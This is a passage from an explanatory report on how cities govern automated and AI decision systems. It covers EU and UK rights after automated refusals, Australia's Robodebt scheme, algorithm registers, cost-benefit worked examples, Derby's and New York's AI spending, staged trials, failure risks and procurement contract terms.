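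The department's memo mentions no fine, though some reports call these notices citations. The memo also offers nothing to a person the car has hurt, who still has to sue or settle. The notice may help her as evidence. Notices are mainly useful for showing the state a pattern, such as one company's cars repeatedly turning illegally at the same kind of junction. It's a little strange that the state relies on manufacturers to forward complaints about themselves, although a company that doesn't can lose its permit. A city police force should keep a copy of every notice it issues and compare its total with the state's.

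### Rights after an automated refusal

In the European Union, people who lose a benefit or a permit through an automated decision can rely mainly on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply when the person has explicitly consented, when the decision is necessary for a contract with them, or when a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can still give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. In the third, which is the usual one for a city, the authorising law must contain suitable safeguards.

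The EU's Court of Justice has read these rights broadly. Its decision on credit scores made it harder to avoid Article 22 by having someone rubber-stamp a score. A second case, decided in February 2025, involved an Austrian phone company that refused someone a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complicated formula isn't enough. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. The supplier in the parking example therefore couldn't refuse to disclose the information to a regulator or court by claiming it was a trade secret.

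Data protection law lets a person claim compensation only if a breach of its rules harmed her. An authority can follow those rules and still reach a wrong decision. To correct it, she needs an ordinary appeal to a body that can replace the decision.

Britain inherited Article 22 and then loosened it with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The relevant part took effect in February 2026. The old rule forbade automated decisions with significant effects unless an exception applied. The new one generally allows them, except where they use sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get human intervention. A resident can therefore more easily receive an automated refusal and then has to object to it. The limits apply when there is no "meaningful human involvement", which creates the same problem Green found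 in other countries' laws, because officials can disagree about whether a quick glance is meaningful.

The EU's AI Act would add a right to an explanation of the part that a high-risk AI system played in a decision. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits. Public bodies would also have to assess a high-risk system's effects on people's rights before using it. But the EU has postponed the high-risk duties for this group of systems from August 2026 to December 2027. The delay also covers the rules that define "high-risk", so people probably can't make much use of the right to an explanation before then.

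The AI Act leaves out software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Some of the most harmful public systems have been of that kind. An Australian official has insisted that the aged-care software is an algorithm and not AI. In Europe, that distinction could determine whether the Act applies.

Here is what each law offers the person affected in late 2026:

| Law | Position in late 2026 | What it offers |
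|---|---|---|
| Britain's 2018 insurance law | In force, but probably doesn't cover supervised taxis | Money from the insurer without proof of negligence |
| Britain's 2024 vehicles law | Partly in force | Money or other redress later, if the minister orders it |
| California's notices | In force | A record that may serve as evidence |
| Article 22 and related EU rules | In force | An explanation and, in many cases, a human review |
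| Britain's 2025 data law | In force | Notice of the decision and a human review afterwards |
| EU AI Act | High-risk duties delayed | An explanation later, if the system counts as high-risk AI |

The EU is also extending no-fault product liability to software, for products sold from 9 December 2026. That should help people injured by a defective system, but it doesn't cover money people lose when they are wrongly refused a benefit.

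### Robodebt

A right to contest a decision is worth much less if the claimant bears the whole burden of proof. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which the national government ran from 2015 to 2019, showed this on a very large scale.

The scheme looked for people who had received too much in benefits. Australia calculates benefits from what someone earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave a total for a longer period, often a year. When the total didn't match what the person had reported, the system spread it evenly across the fortnights.

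Suppose a man earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost his job and claimed benefits of A$500 a fortnight for the other half. Under simplified rules, his benefit would have fallen by 50 cents for every dollar he earned above A$100 in a fortnight. He owed nothing, because he had no work while he claimed. But the system averaged his A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights and treated him as earning A$1,000 in each. It would have calculated an overpayment of (1,000 − 100) ÷ 2, or A$450, for each of the 13 fortnights he claimed, and he would have received a bill for A$5,850.

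Averaging gives the right answer for someone whose income never changes. But people on benefits often have casual or seasonal jobs, so the method was least reliable for the people it was used on. Governments have a legitimate interest in recovering overpayments. Before Robodebt, officials had used the same records to decide whom to check, and then usually asked the employer for details.

Under Robodebt the claimant had to supply the details, sometimes from payslips more than five years old. If she didn't reply or couldn't find them, the department used the average. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week. If each person spent five hours searching for old payslips, that would be 100,000 hours of unpaid work a week, equal to about 2,600 full-time jobs. The department counted its own savings but not claimants' time.

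Individual appeals didn't stop the scheme. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that an average couldn't prove a debt. The department didn't challenge his rulings in a higher court, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level. The rulings cleared only the people who had appealed, while others continued to get letters. Averaging ended only in late 2019, when the government was about to lose a case in the Federal Court.

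Australia's Robodebt scheme unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the judge who approved a settlement in 2021. Some of them may have owed something, but their averaged income couldn't show who or how much.

In July 2023, a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called Robodebt a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised before the launch that income averaging was inconsistent with the law, but the proposal to cabinet omitted this advice. The commission found that Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled, which he denies. It also heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

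The four duties had very different outcomes:

- The government cancelled or refunded the averaged debts, most of them in 2020.
- It agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation in the 2021 settlement, and a further A$475 million in September 2025.
- An inquiry by the Public Service Commission found in 2024 that twelve current and former officials had broken the code of conduct. The national anti-corruption body first declined to investigate the people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it, then reversed its decision in 2025.
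- The government accepted all but one of the commission's 57 recommendations, in full or in principle. They included explaining automated decisions in plain language and letting independent experts examine the rules.

The last of these is the most disappointing. The recommendation was accepted "in principle", but the Ombudsman found in 2026 that another department's aged-care system had repeated some of the same failings.

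A city can take two inexpensive precautions. It can require staff to prove a debt before demanding payment, and it can use each appeal to check the rule as well as the claimant's case. If a tribunal rejects the same calculation twice, the city should stop applying it to anyone until its lawyers have reported to the council.

### Public algorithm registers

Amsterdam and Helsinki tried to make such rules visible in September 2020, when they became the first cities to open public registers of their algorithms. Each entry describes in plain language what a system is for, what data it uses and how people supervise it, and lists a contact person. Helsinki began with a few systems, mostly chatbots and software for managing library books. Amsterdam's first entries included cameras that check parked cars and a tool for investigating illegal holiday lets.

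The philosopher Luciano Floridi welcomed the registers as a practical step towards openness. Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen replied in *Dutch Comfort* (2021) that the registers risked becoming "ethics theater". They thought a short list of fairly uncontroversial tools could make AI in government seem normal while leaving out the systems that do the most harm to poor people.

That criticism was fair of the early lists, but it weakened when Amsterdam registered Smart Check, its controversial welfare model. Still, the entry couldn't show that the model would be biased in use, which the city learned only from its live pilot. Outsiders who wanted to test the model needed far more than a description.

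A register mainly helps with the duty to explain, but it describes the system rather than individual decisions. If the woman with the cancelled permit knew the register existed, she could learn from it that the software checks a national database, but not that the database had listed her as dead. Journalists, councillors and lawyers probably find it more useful than applicants do.

Both cities could make their registers more useful by stating how many decisions each system made last year, how many were appealed, how many were reversed by staff, and when the supplier last changed the rules. If Australia had published the tribunal's results in 2017 beside a description of averaging, claimants' lawyers would have noticed the pattern much sooner.

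### The democratic objection

Even if a city explained every decision, corrected every error and paid everyone it had harmed, some critics would still object that machines shouldn't govern people.

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the legal philosopher John Danaher examines "algocracy", or government that relies on algorithms to collect information and to make or guide decisions. He holds that for public decisions to be legitimate, good results are not enough, and the people subject to them must also be able to take part in the process and understand it. Governments have a reason to use algorithms because they may produce better results, but if their workings are too complex to follow, citizens can no longer object to the reasoning. People could resist such systems, or adapt by getting better tools for understanding them, but Danaher doubts that either would fully succeed.

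His argument applies much more strongly to some systems than to others. Residents can work through a max-pressure traffic signal's calculations by hand and argue at a council meeting about whether buses should count for more. They can't do the same with a large trained network. So the objection depends more on how hard a system is to understand than on how many decisions it makes. It also applies to some human institutions. Few residents can say why a planning committee refused an extension, though they can at least question its members and vote against them.

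Cugurullo objects more broadly in The Conversation that "autonomy is a zero sum game", so that as AI gains autonomy, people lose it and have less of a role in governing their cities. This is true of a single decision, which either the clerk or the software makes, but it's less convincing for a city as a whole. When a council sets a written limit on how long anyone may wait at a red light, it gains control over something it had previously left to engineers, even though software now decides when each light turns green. An older man who can operate his own lift gains autonomy from a machine without anyone else losing any.

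His examples of mortgages, life insurance and lists of police suspects also raise the question of whose autonomy is at stake. Residents never voted on who gets a mortgage, so replacing a bank's employee with software may be bad for applicants, but it does not reduce residents' democratic control.

One reply to both writers is that elected bodies can set a system's goals and withdraw its authority. Cugurullo himself stresses that people choose to give AI this role. In Sweden, a municipal committee can end a delegation to software at any time. Amsterdam dropped its welfare model. Arizona's governor, who had invited driverless testing in 2015, banned Uber's tests after Herzberg's death.

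This reply depends on the power to revoke. A council may have lost that power by signing a ten-year contract or dismissing everyone who knew how to do the work, or it may never have had it. Austin, for example, can't order driverless taxis off its streets. London has more say, because the 2024 Act requires local consent for driverless services that resemble taxis or buses, as Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) notes. Companies would like that consent to follow national policy. When a committee of the elected London Assembly reported on driverless services in October 2026, it asked what problems London wanted them to solve. The industry group techUK welcomed the question but answered that local consent "works best when aligned with" the national framework. But if consent always had to agree with national policy, London would have little power to refuse.

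Elections also do little for small groups. If a system wrongly refuses care to 600 people with a rare condition in a city of half a million, they are too few to vote anyone out, and most other residents may be pleased with the shorter queues. Political control is a good way to choose the system's goal, but it is poor at correcting individual mistakes, so those 600 people need an appeal that works.

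### What people would leave to AI

Residents' views matter in assigning responsibility, but general polls about whether people "trust AI" are a poor guide to what they think about a particular decision. Survey experiments, in which researchers randomly vary one feature of an imaginary system and see how the answers change, are more informative.

Horvath, James and colleagues (2023) asked people in Britain about software that processes parking permits and immigration visas. Respondents accepted the software more readily when humans were more involved, but human involvement had less effect on how fair they thought it was. In three British studies published in 2024, Haesevoets and colleagues found that people wanted AI to have some influence on public decisions, but considerably less than human decision-makers.

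People are also more willing to share political decisions with AI than to hand them over. Starke and Lünich (2020) asked 572 people in Germany about three ways of making European Union decisions: by politicians alone, by AI alone, or by both together. Respondents rated the process and results of shared decisions about as good as those of politicians alone. They still thought politicians alone gave citizens the most say, and they tended to regard AI alone as illegitimate.

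Public support for an automated system depends on whom it would replace. Miller and Keiser (2021) asked Americans about cameras that catch drivers running red lights. Black respondents were more favourable to the cameras when the alternative was a police force with few Black officers. People who have reason to distrust officials may see a machine as the fairer choice, so a city that looks only at overall survey results could miss strong disagreement between groups.

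The respondents in these experiments were judging imaginary systems and had nothing to lose, and someone who approves of automated permits in a questionnaire may feel differently after being refused one. Respondents may also like human involvement because they assume it catches errors, which it often doesn't. A city could learn more by asking the same questions of people who have recently received an automated decision, and reporting separately the answers of those it refused.

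## Weighing the gains and running a trial

A council has to count both the person the software wrongly refuses, who may be furious, and the thousands who get a quick approval and barely notice. Suppliers usually compare their system with the service as it runs today, but the city should also compare it with how the human service would run if its obvious faults were fixed.

### A permit office in numbers

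Suppose a city receives 20,000 permit applications a year. Software would give applicants a decision 20 days sooner on average, and the city values each day of waiting at €10. The time saved is worth

20,000 × 20 × €10 = €4 million a year

The error rate would rise from 4% to 5%, so 200 more applicants would get a wrong decision. At €3,000 each, those errors cost €0.6 million. Running and auditing the software costs another €1 million, which leaves a net gain of €2.4 million.

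If each error costs €15,000, 200 errors cost €3 million and cancel the gain. A wrong refusal that delays a café's opening by two months could easily cost the owner that much. The value of a day is just as uncertain. If a day is worth between €5 and €15, and an error costs between €1,000 and €10,000, the result could range from a loss of €1 million to a gain of €4.8 million. Councillors should see this range before the €2.4 million figure.

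The €4 million is the value of applicants' time, so none of it reaches the city's budget. The city pays €1 million a year, less whatever it saves on clerks' hours.

Counting only the total number of errors can also miss a change in the kind of error. Suppose clerks wrongly refuse 300 people a year and wrongly approve 500, while the software would wrongly refuse 700 and wrongly approve 300. The total rises by only 200. But if a wrongful refusal costs €6,000 and a wrongful approval €1,000, the added harm is 400 × €6,000 − 200 × €1,000, or €2.2 million, and the net gain drops to €0.8 million.

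#### Comparing it with a better human service

Suppose the city could spend €0.5 million a year on extra clerks and a clearer form. Applicants would get decisions 12 days sooner, and errors would fall from 4% to 3.5%. The table uses the original €3,000 per error and adds two costs that proposals often leave out.

| Yearly gain or cost, in € million | Software | Improved human service |
|---|---|---|
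| Time saved | +4.0 | +2.4 |
| Change in errors | −0.6 | +0.3 |
| Running and audit | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| **Net gain so far** | **2.4** | **2.2** |
| Keeping staff in practice | −0.3 | 0 |
| Leaving the supplier (€3 million, spread over five years) | −0.6 | 0 |
| **Net gain** | **1.5** | **2.2** |

With those two costs included, the human service is the better option. Even without them, the software is better than the human service only if an error costs less than about €3,700. Compared with the present service, the software is better until an error costs €15,000.

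A city can't fill in such a table unless it knows what it spends on each application now. Gareth Davies, head of Britain's National Audit Office, similarly said in Government Transformation's *NAO chief urges Whitehall to pair AI with cost transparency* that managers who don't understand the unit cost of a service can't tell where to find savings.

### When the errors fall on one group

Suppose all 200 extra errors occur among the same 500 applicants, street traders whose foreign documents the software misreads. Clerks used to get about 20 of these traders' cases wrong each year. The software gets 220 wrong, or 44%.

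Quicker decisions are worth €200 to each trader, or €100,000 in total, but the added errors cost them €600,000. The other 19,500 applicants gain €3.9 million. The city's net gain is €2.4 million, the same as if the errors had fallen at random.

Economists sometimes deal with this by giving more weight to losses that fall on poorer people. Here the gain would disappear only if the traders' losses from errors counted five times as much as other people's money. A council that counted those losses double or triple would still find a net gain, even though nearly half of the traders would get a wrong decision. It would do better to set a maximum error rate for every group and keep to it regardless of gains elsewhere.

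A defender of the software could propose compensating the 200 traders from a €30 fee on each application. The fee would raise €600,000, or €3,000 for each trader, and most applicants would happily pay it for a decision 20 days sooner. This is a good answer if the city can find the traders and pay them quickly, but it does little for a trader who has already lost her pitch. Sending the traders' applications to clerks in the first place would probably be simpler.

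### Forecast savings and realised savings

Forecasts of the savings from AI in government are often very large. The British government has published an estimate of £45 billion a year in savings and productivity gains from digital technology. According to Connected by Data's *Saving money with AI in the UK public sector* (2025), about £36 billion of this would come from a more productive workforce. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, and the AI company Faculty put the savings from AI alone at £40 billion a year. They started from £58 billion, a third of what Britain spends on public sector staff, and subtracted development costs.

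When a member of parliament asked why the £45 billion wasn't in the government's 2025 spending plans, the Treasury minister Darren Jones replied that it was a long-term estimate of potential benefits (Jones, 2025, in *Public Sector*). A city shouldn't put that kind of estimate in next year's budget either.

The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) concludes that promises of large financial savings are "not yet borne out" in government or business. One reason is that saving a few minutes on many small tasks rarely frees up a long block of time.

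Britain's Department for Business and Trade got a similar result when it tested Microsoft's Copilot assistant with 1,000 licences in late 2024. Staff reported saving time on written work, but the department's evaluation found no robust evidence that they had become more productive. A larger government trial with 20,000 civil servants reported a saving of 26 minutes a day, based on users' own estimates. Copilot only assists staff, so neither trial shows what happens when software makes the decisions.

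A May 2026 review by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found that most studies of public sector AI focus narrowly on saving time or money (Eichler, 2026, *Policymakers urged to scrutinise AI productivity claims*). The institute wants evaluators to publish ranges and to track errors, service quality and staff wellbeing too (Digital Watch, *AI productivity claims need stronger scrutiny according to Ada Lovelace Institute’s findings*). Its own study of AI transcription found that professionals differed greatly in how long they spent checking the transcripts (Global Government Forum, *Measuring up*), so a pilot that times only the typing would miss that work.

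#### Derby's £12 million

Derby, England, is one of the few places where an outsider can follow a forecast over time. In December 2023 its cabinet considered a programme of AI assistants for staff and residents. *Transforming the Council using AI Technology* (Haynes, 2023) put the minimum saving at £12.25 million and the cost at about £7.4 million over five years. The council expected to save the £12.25 million every year once the programme was complete.

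CCIN (2025), a network of British councils, reported in an August 2025 case study of the supplier, ICS.AI, that Derby had "identified" £7.5 million in savings. That included £2 million saved so far that year in adult social care, which the council projected would reach £6 million by year's end, and £1.9 million from debt management and the AI assistants that answer enquiries. These two amounts come to only £3.9 million, so the total may well have included money that the council hadn't yet saved.

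In January 2026 Derby City Council's chief executive said that the £12 million saving "has been delivered". Slater (2026), in *AI used to fill 100 vacant jobs and save Derby City Council £12 million*, reports that he pointed to 100 vacant posts that the council had cut from its budget. If each post cost £40,000 a year, they would account for £4 million a year. Cutting a vacant post also saves less than its budgeted cost, because the council wasn't paying a salary for it, though it may have been paying for agency staff. The chief executive cited no audit, and it is unclear whether he meant £12 million a year or in total.

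Adult social care accounted for £8.9 million, most of the forecast. The largest item for the first full year was £2.9 million from reviews of care packages led by "AI and Occupational Therapy". Occupational therapists might have found much of that saving without AI. If a review takes away hours of care that someone needs, the council saves money by leaving that person worse off, so the saving doesn't belong in the table as a gain.

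The council had hoped the phone assistants would handle 20% of calls. The share reached 43%, according to Computer Weekly, and later 56%. But callers have complained that they couldn't get through to a person, and the assistant had trouble with the local dialect. The council should count how many of the callers handled by the assistants got what they needed, since a caller who gives up also takes no staff time.

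#### New York's MyCity

New York has a clearer record of money spent. The chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice was one small part of MyCity, a website meant to bring the city's services together. The New York City Comptroller found in its *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s MyCity System* that the city had spent $100 million on the whole project and that the technology office had asked for another $81 million. Most of the money had nothing to do with AI. The auditors blamed poor project management and weak oversight of contracts, and they also found that the chatbot seemed unable to give accurate or consistent answers.

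### From shadow running to wider authority

A city can limit its losses by giving the software authority in stages and writing down beforehand what would stop each stage. The first stage is shadow running, in which the software's answers have no effect, and clerks should decide every application without seeing them. The consultants who reviewed Australia's care tool recommended a similar period.

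For yes-or-no decisions, the city can compare the clerk's error rate with the software's without rechecking every file. When the two agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so only their disagreements affect the difference. Suppose they disagree on 600 of 10,000 applications. Experienced staff decide those 600 again, without knowing who gave which answer, and find the clerk right in 350 and the software right in 250. The software therefore made 100 more errors, so its error rate was 1 percentage point higher. Chance could shift that difference by about 2√600, or 49 errors, in either direction, so the true gap is probably between 0.5 and 1.5 points.

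The city also needs to recheck a random sample of the cases where the clerks and the software agreed. If both wrongly decided 150 of those 9,400 cases, a sample of 500 would include about eight of them. The clerks were already making these mistakes, and the city can correct them whatever it decides about the software.

Shadow running can't show how people will behave once the software's decisions count. Applicants may learn which words on the form lead to approval, and clerks may stop phoning people about small mistakes.

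The limits in this table are examples for the permit office. A council would set its own.

| Stage | Evidence needed to advance | Result that should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | At most 1.5 points more errors than clerks, even at the top of the likely range | More than 10% errors in any group, if the designers can't correct them |
| Advice to clerks | Clerks who see the advice work faster and make no more errors than those who don't | More errors with the advice than without it |
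| Authority over low-stakes cases | Six months of random audits within the limits, appeals heard on time, and a successful day without the software | Serious harm to anyone, or wrong approvals that staff can't reverse |
| Wider authority | A separate shadow run for each new type of case | Any of the results above, or a change to the rules that the supplier didn't announce |

In the permit office, low-stakes authority could mean approving shop signs, which an inspector can order down again, while clerks still handle every refusal.

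Good results at the advice stage don't prove that the software can work alone, because a clerk may have caught its mistakes. They also don't prove that the clerk adds anything, since reviewers can overturn right answers as well as wrong ones. The city can test this by showing clerks the advice on only a random half of the files.

Stopping rules need to allow for bad luck. If a sound system has a 5% chance of failing each monthly check by accident, it has a 46% chance of failing at least one in a year. After one failed check, the city could pause any expansion and audit more cases, then withdraw the system's authority if the next check confirms the problem. The city should stop the system immediately if it seriously harms a resident.

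Derby's cabinet decided that the second phase of its programme could not begin until the first had produced its intended outcomes. This is a good condition if the outcomes include error rates as well as savings. The National Audit Office warns that pilots can drift into live use without proper controls. A council can prevent this by setting an end date for the software's authority, after which clerks take over again unless councillors vote to continue.

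### Staggering the introduction across districts

A city that switches on a system everywhere at once can compare results only with the year before, when much else was different. Calgary introduced automated tools for transport, waste and energy before extending them to public safety and planning. U4SSC's *Autonomous urban mobility and smart city innovation in Calgary, Canada* reports a 22% fall in energy use. Introducing the tools service by service made the work easier to manage, but going district by district would also have shown how energy use changed in places that didn't yet have them.

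The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* suggests randomising who gets a system early. Suppose a city has 12 districts and draws lots, so that four start in January, four in May and four in September. By April, the average wait for a permit has dropped from 40 days to 18 in the first four districts, but it has also dropped from 40 to 34 in the other eight because fewer people are applying. The software's effect is therefore 22 − 6 = 16 days. If each day saved is worth €10 per permit, then across 20,000 permits this correction reduces the estimated value of the time saved from €4.4 million to €3.2 million.

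The city should compare errors in the same way, and make separate comparisons for groups such as the street traders. It should also record which version of the software each district used, since the May districts could get a different product from the January ones.

Twelve districts is a small sample, however many applications they handle. One closed office or one excellent manager could change the result. Districts can also affect each other. If the city moves clerks from the first four districts to the others, waits there will drop too, and the comparison will make the software look less useful than it is. With traffic signals, the comparison may make the software look more useful than it is, because cars leaving a district with new timings can clog the one next door.

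### How a working system can fail later

A system that passes every stage may still fail when conditions change. After a new fire rule takes effect, the software could wrongly approve applications that would have been acceptable last year. Applicants' behaviour can change too. The National Audit Office expects AI tools to produce surges of online submissions, some of them poor or fraudulent. If applications doubled to 40,000 and the software kept sending 30% to clerks, the clerks would have 12,000 to decide instead of 6,000. The city should investigate any sudden change in the share that the software approves, refuses or passes on.

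A supplier's update can break a service even when the city has changed nothing. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide, including some at emergency call centres. A city can have the supplier run each update on 1,000 old applications with known answers, then release it in one district for a week. The city may not be able to delay security fixes that long, so it also needs a way to return to the previous version.

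Attackers can disable a system or quietly change its data. In October 2020 criminals encrypted about 440,000 files belonging to the London borough of Hackney, and some services didn't return to normal until 2022. Hackney knew it had been attacked, but if someone altered a few hundred records so that the software approved the wrong buildings, a city might not notice until an inspector or a random audit compared the records with the original documents.

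Power and network failures are worst when several services depend on the same connection. Geray cites traffic signals that need electricity and emergency services that need digital communications. During the blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, traffic lights went dark, metro trains stopped, and many mobile phones lost their signal. A plan to replace the lights with traffic officers called in by mobile phone could have failed too.

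Suppose two services each fail on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, both services fail on the same day about once in 27 years. If a shared data centre causes all the failures, both services fail together three or four times a year. Testing each service separately wouldn't reveal this, so the city has to switch off the shared part and see what stops.

A city can weigh the gains from autonomous systems only if it knows which systems it uses. In August 2026 New York State's comptroller reported that New York City still had no complete inventory of its AI tools, three years after his first audit, according to City & State (2026).

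### Keeping staff who can take over

Every stopping rule assumes that someone can do the work once the software stops. If the permit software decides 70% of applications and fails for two weeks, about 560 cases pile up. At 20 minutes each, they would take about 187 hours, so one spare clerk working seven hours a day would clear them in just over five weeks. The clerk would need much longer if nobody in the office had decided an ordinary application for years.

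Such skills disappear faster than a council may expect. If a fifth of the clerks leave each year, only about a third of those who did the job by hand are still there after five years. Their replacements learn less because the software now handles the routine cases that beginners learn from. The National Audit Office lists both this threat to entry-level learning and the loss of institutional knowledge among the risks that public bodies should manage.

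The city could send clerks a random 5% of the 14,000 applications a year that the software would otherwise decide. These 700 cases would take about 233 hours and would also give the city an up-to-date human baseline. Those applicants would wait longer, so the city should limit the delay and exempt urgent cases. Once or twice a year, it could also run one district without the software for a day and time the work.

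The fallback doesn't always have to be a person. Adaptive traffic signals can return to a fixed timetable, provided an engineer has updated it since the streets last changed.

### Contract terms for audit and exit

A supplier gains power over a city as leaving becomes more expensive. If changing suppliers would cost the permit office €3 million and a rival charges €0.6 million a year less, the city would take five years to recover the cost. The current supplier can therefore charge more than the rival for years without losing the contract.

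In *Rewiring the state* (2026), published in June, British MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee raised the problem of vendor lock-in. They urged the government to use a 2027 break clause to end the health service's data contract with Palantir, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Vendor lock-in on public sector data is an "unacceptable point of weakness"* (2026). That contract is national, but a city can negotiate the same kind of clause. The clause will help only if the city can get its data out and has somewhere to put it.

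Some cities have drafted purchasing terms that others can copy. Amsterdam wrote standard clauses for buying algorithms, and a European network of public buyers used them as the basis for model clauses, which it revised in 2025. Amsterdam's version requires the supplier to help explain individual decisions and to let the city's auditors examine the technical details, while protecting trade secrets from competitors. In the United States, San José founded the GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies that has a standard fact sheet for asking suppliers how they tested a system and when it performs badly.

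For the permit software, the contract should cover at least these points:

| Subject | Term to ask for |
|---|---|
| Data | The city owns the applications, decisions and logs, and can export them at any time in a format that other software can read |
| Audit | The city's auditors can run their own test cases and see the rules, the training records and past versions |
| Updates | The supplier gives 30 days' notice, except for urgent security fixes, and can restore the old version |
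| Failure | The supplier reports faults within a day and pays towards the cost of manual work |
| Exit | The city can leave after each stage, with six months of help at a price fixed in advance |

Derby planned a fixed-price contract with payments tied to outcomes. This moves some of the risk to the supplier, but a city has to choose the outcomes carefully. A company that earns more when care spending falls has a reason to design software that finds people need less care. A city would avoid this problem by paying for correct decisions and having someone the supplier doesn't employ check them.

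Small cities may struggle to get such terms from a large supplier, but could do better by buying together. During shadow running, while leaving is still cheap, any city can test the exit clause by exporting 1,000 applications and asking another company to load them.
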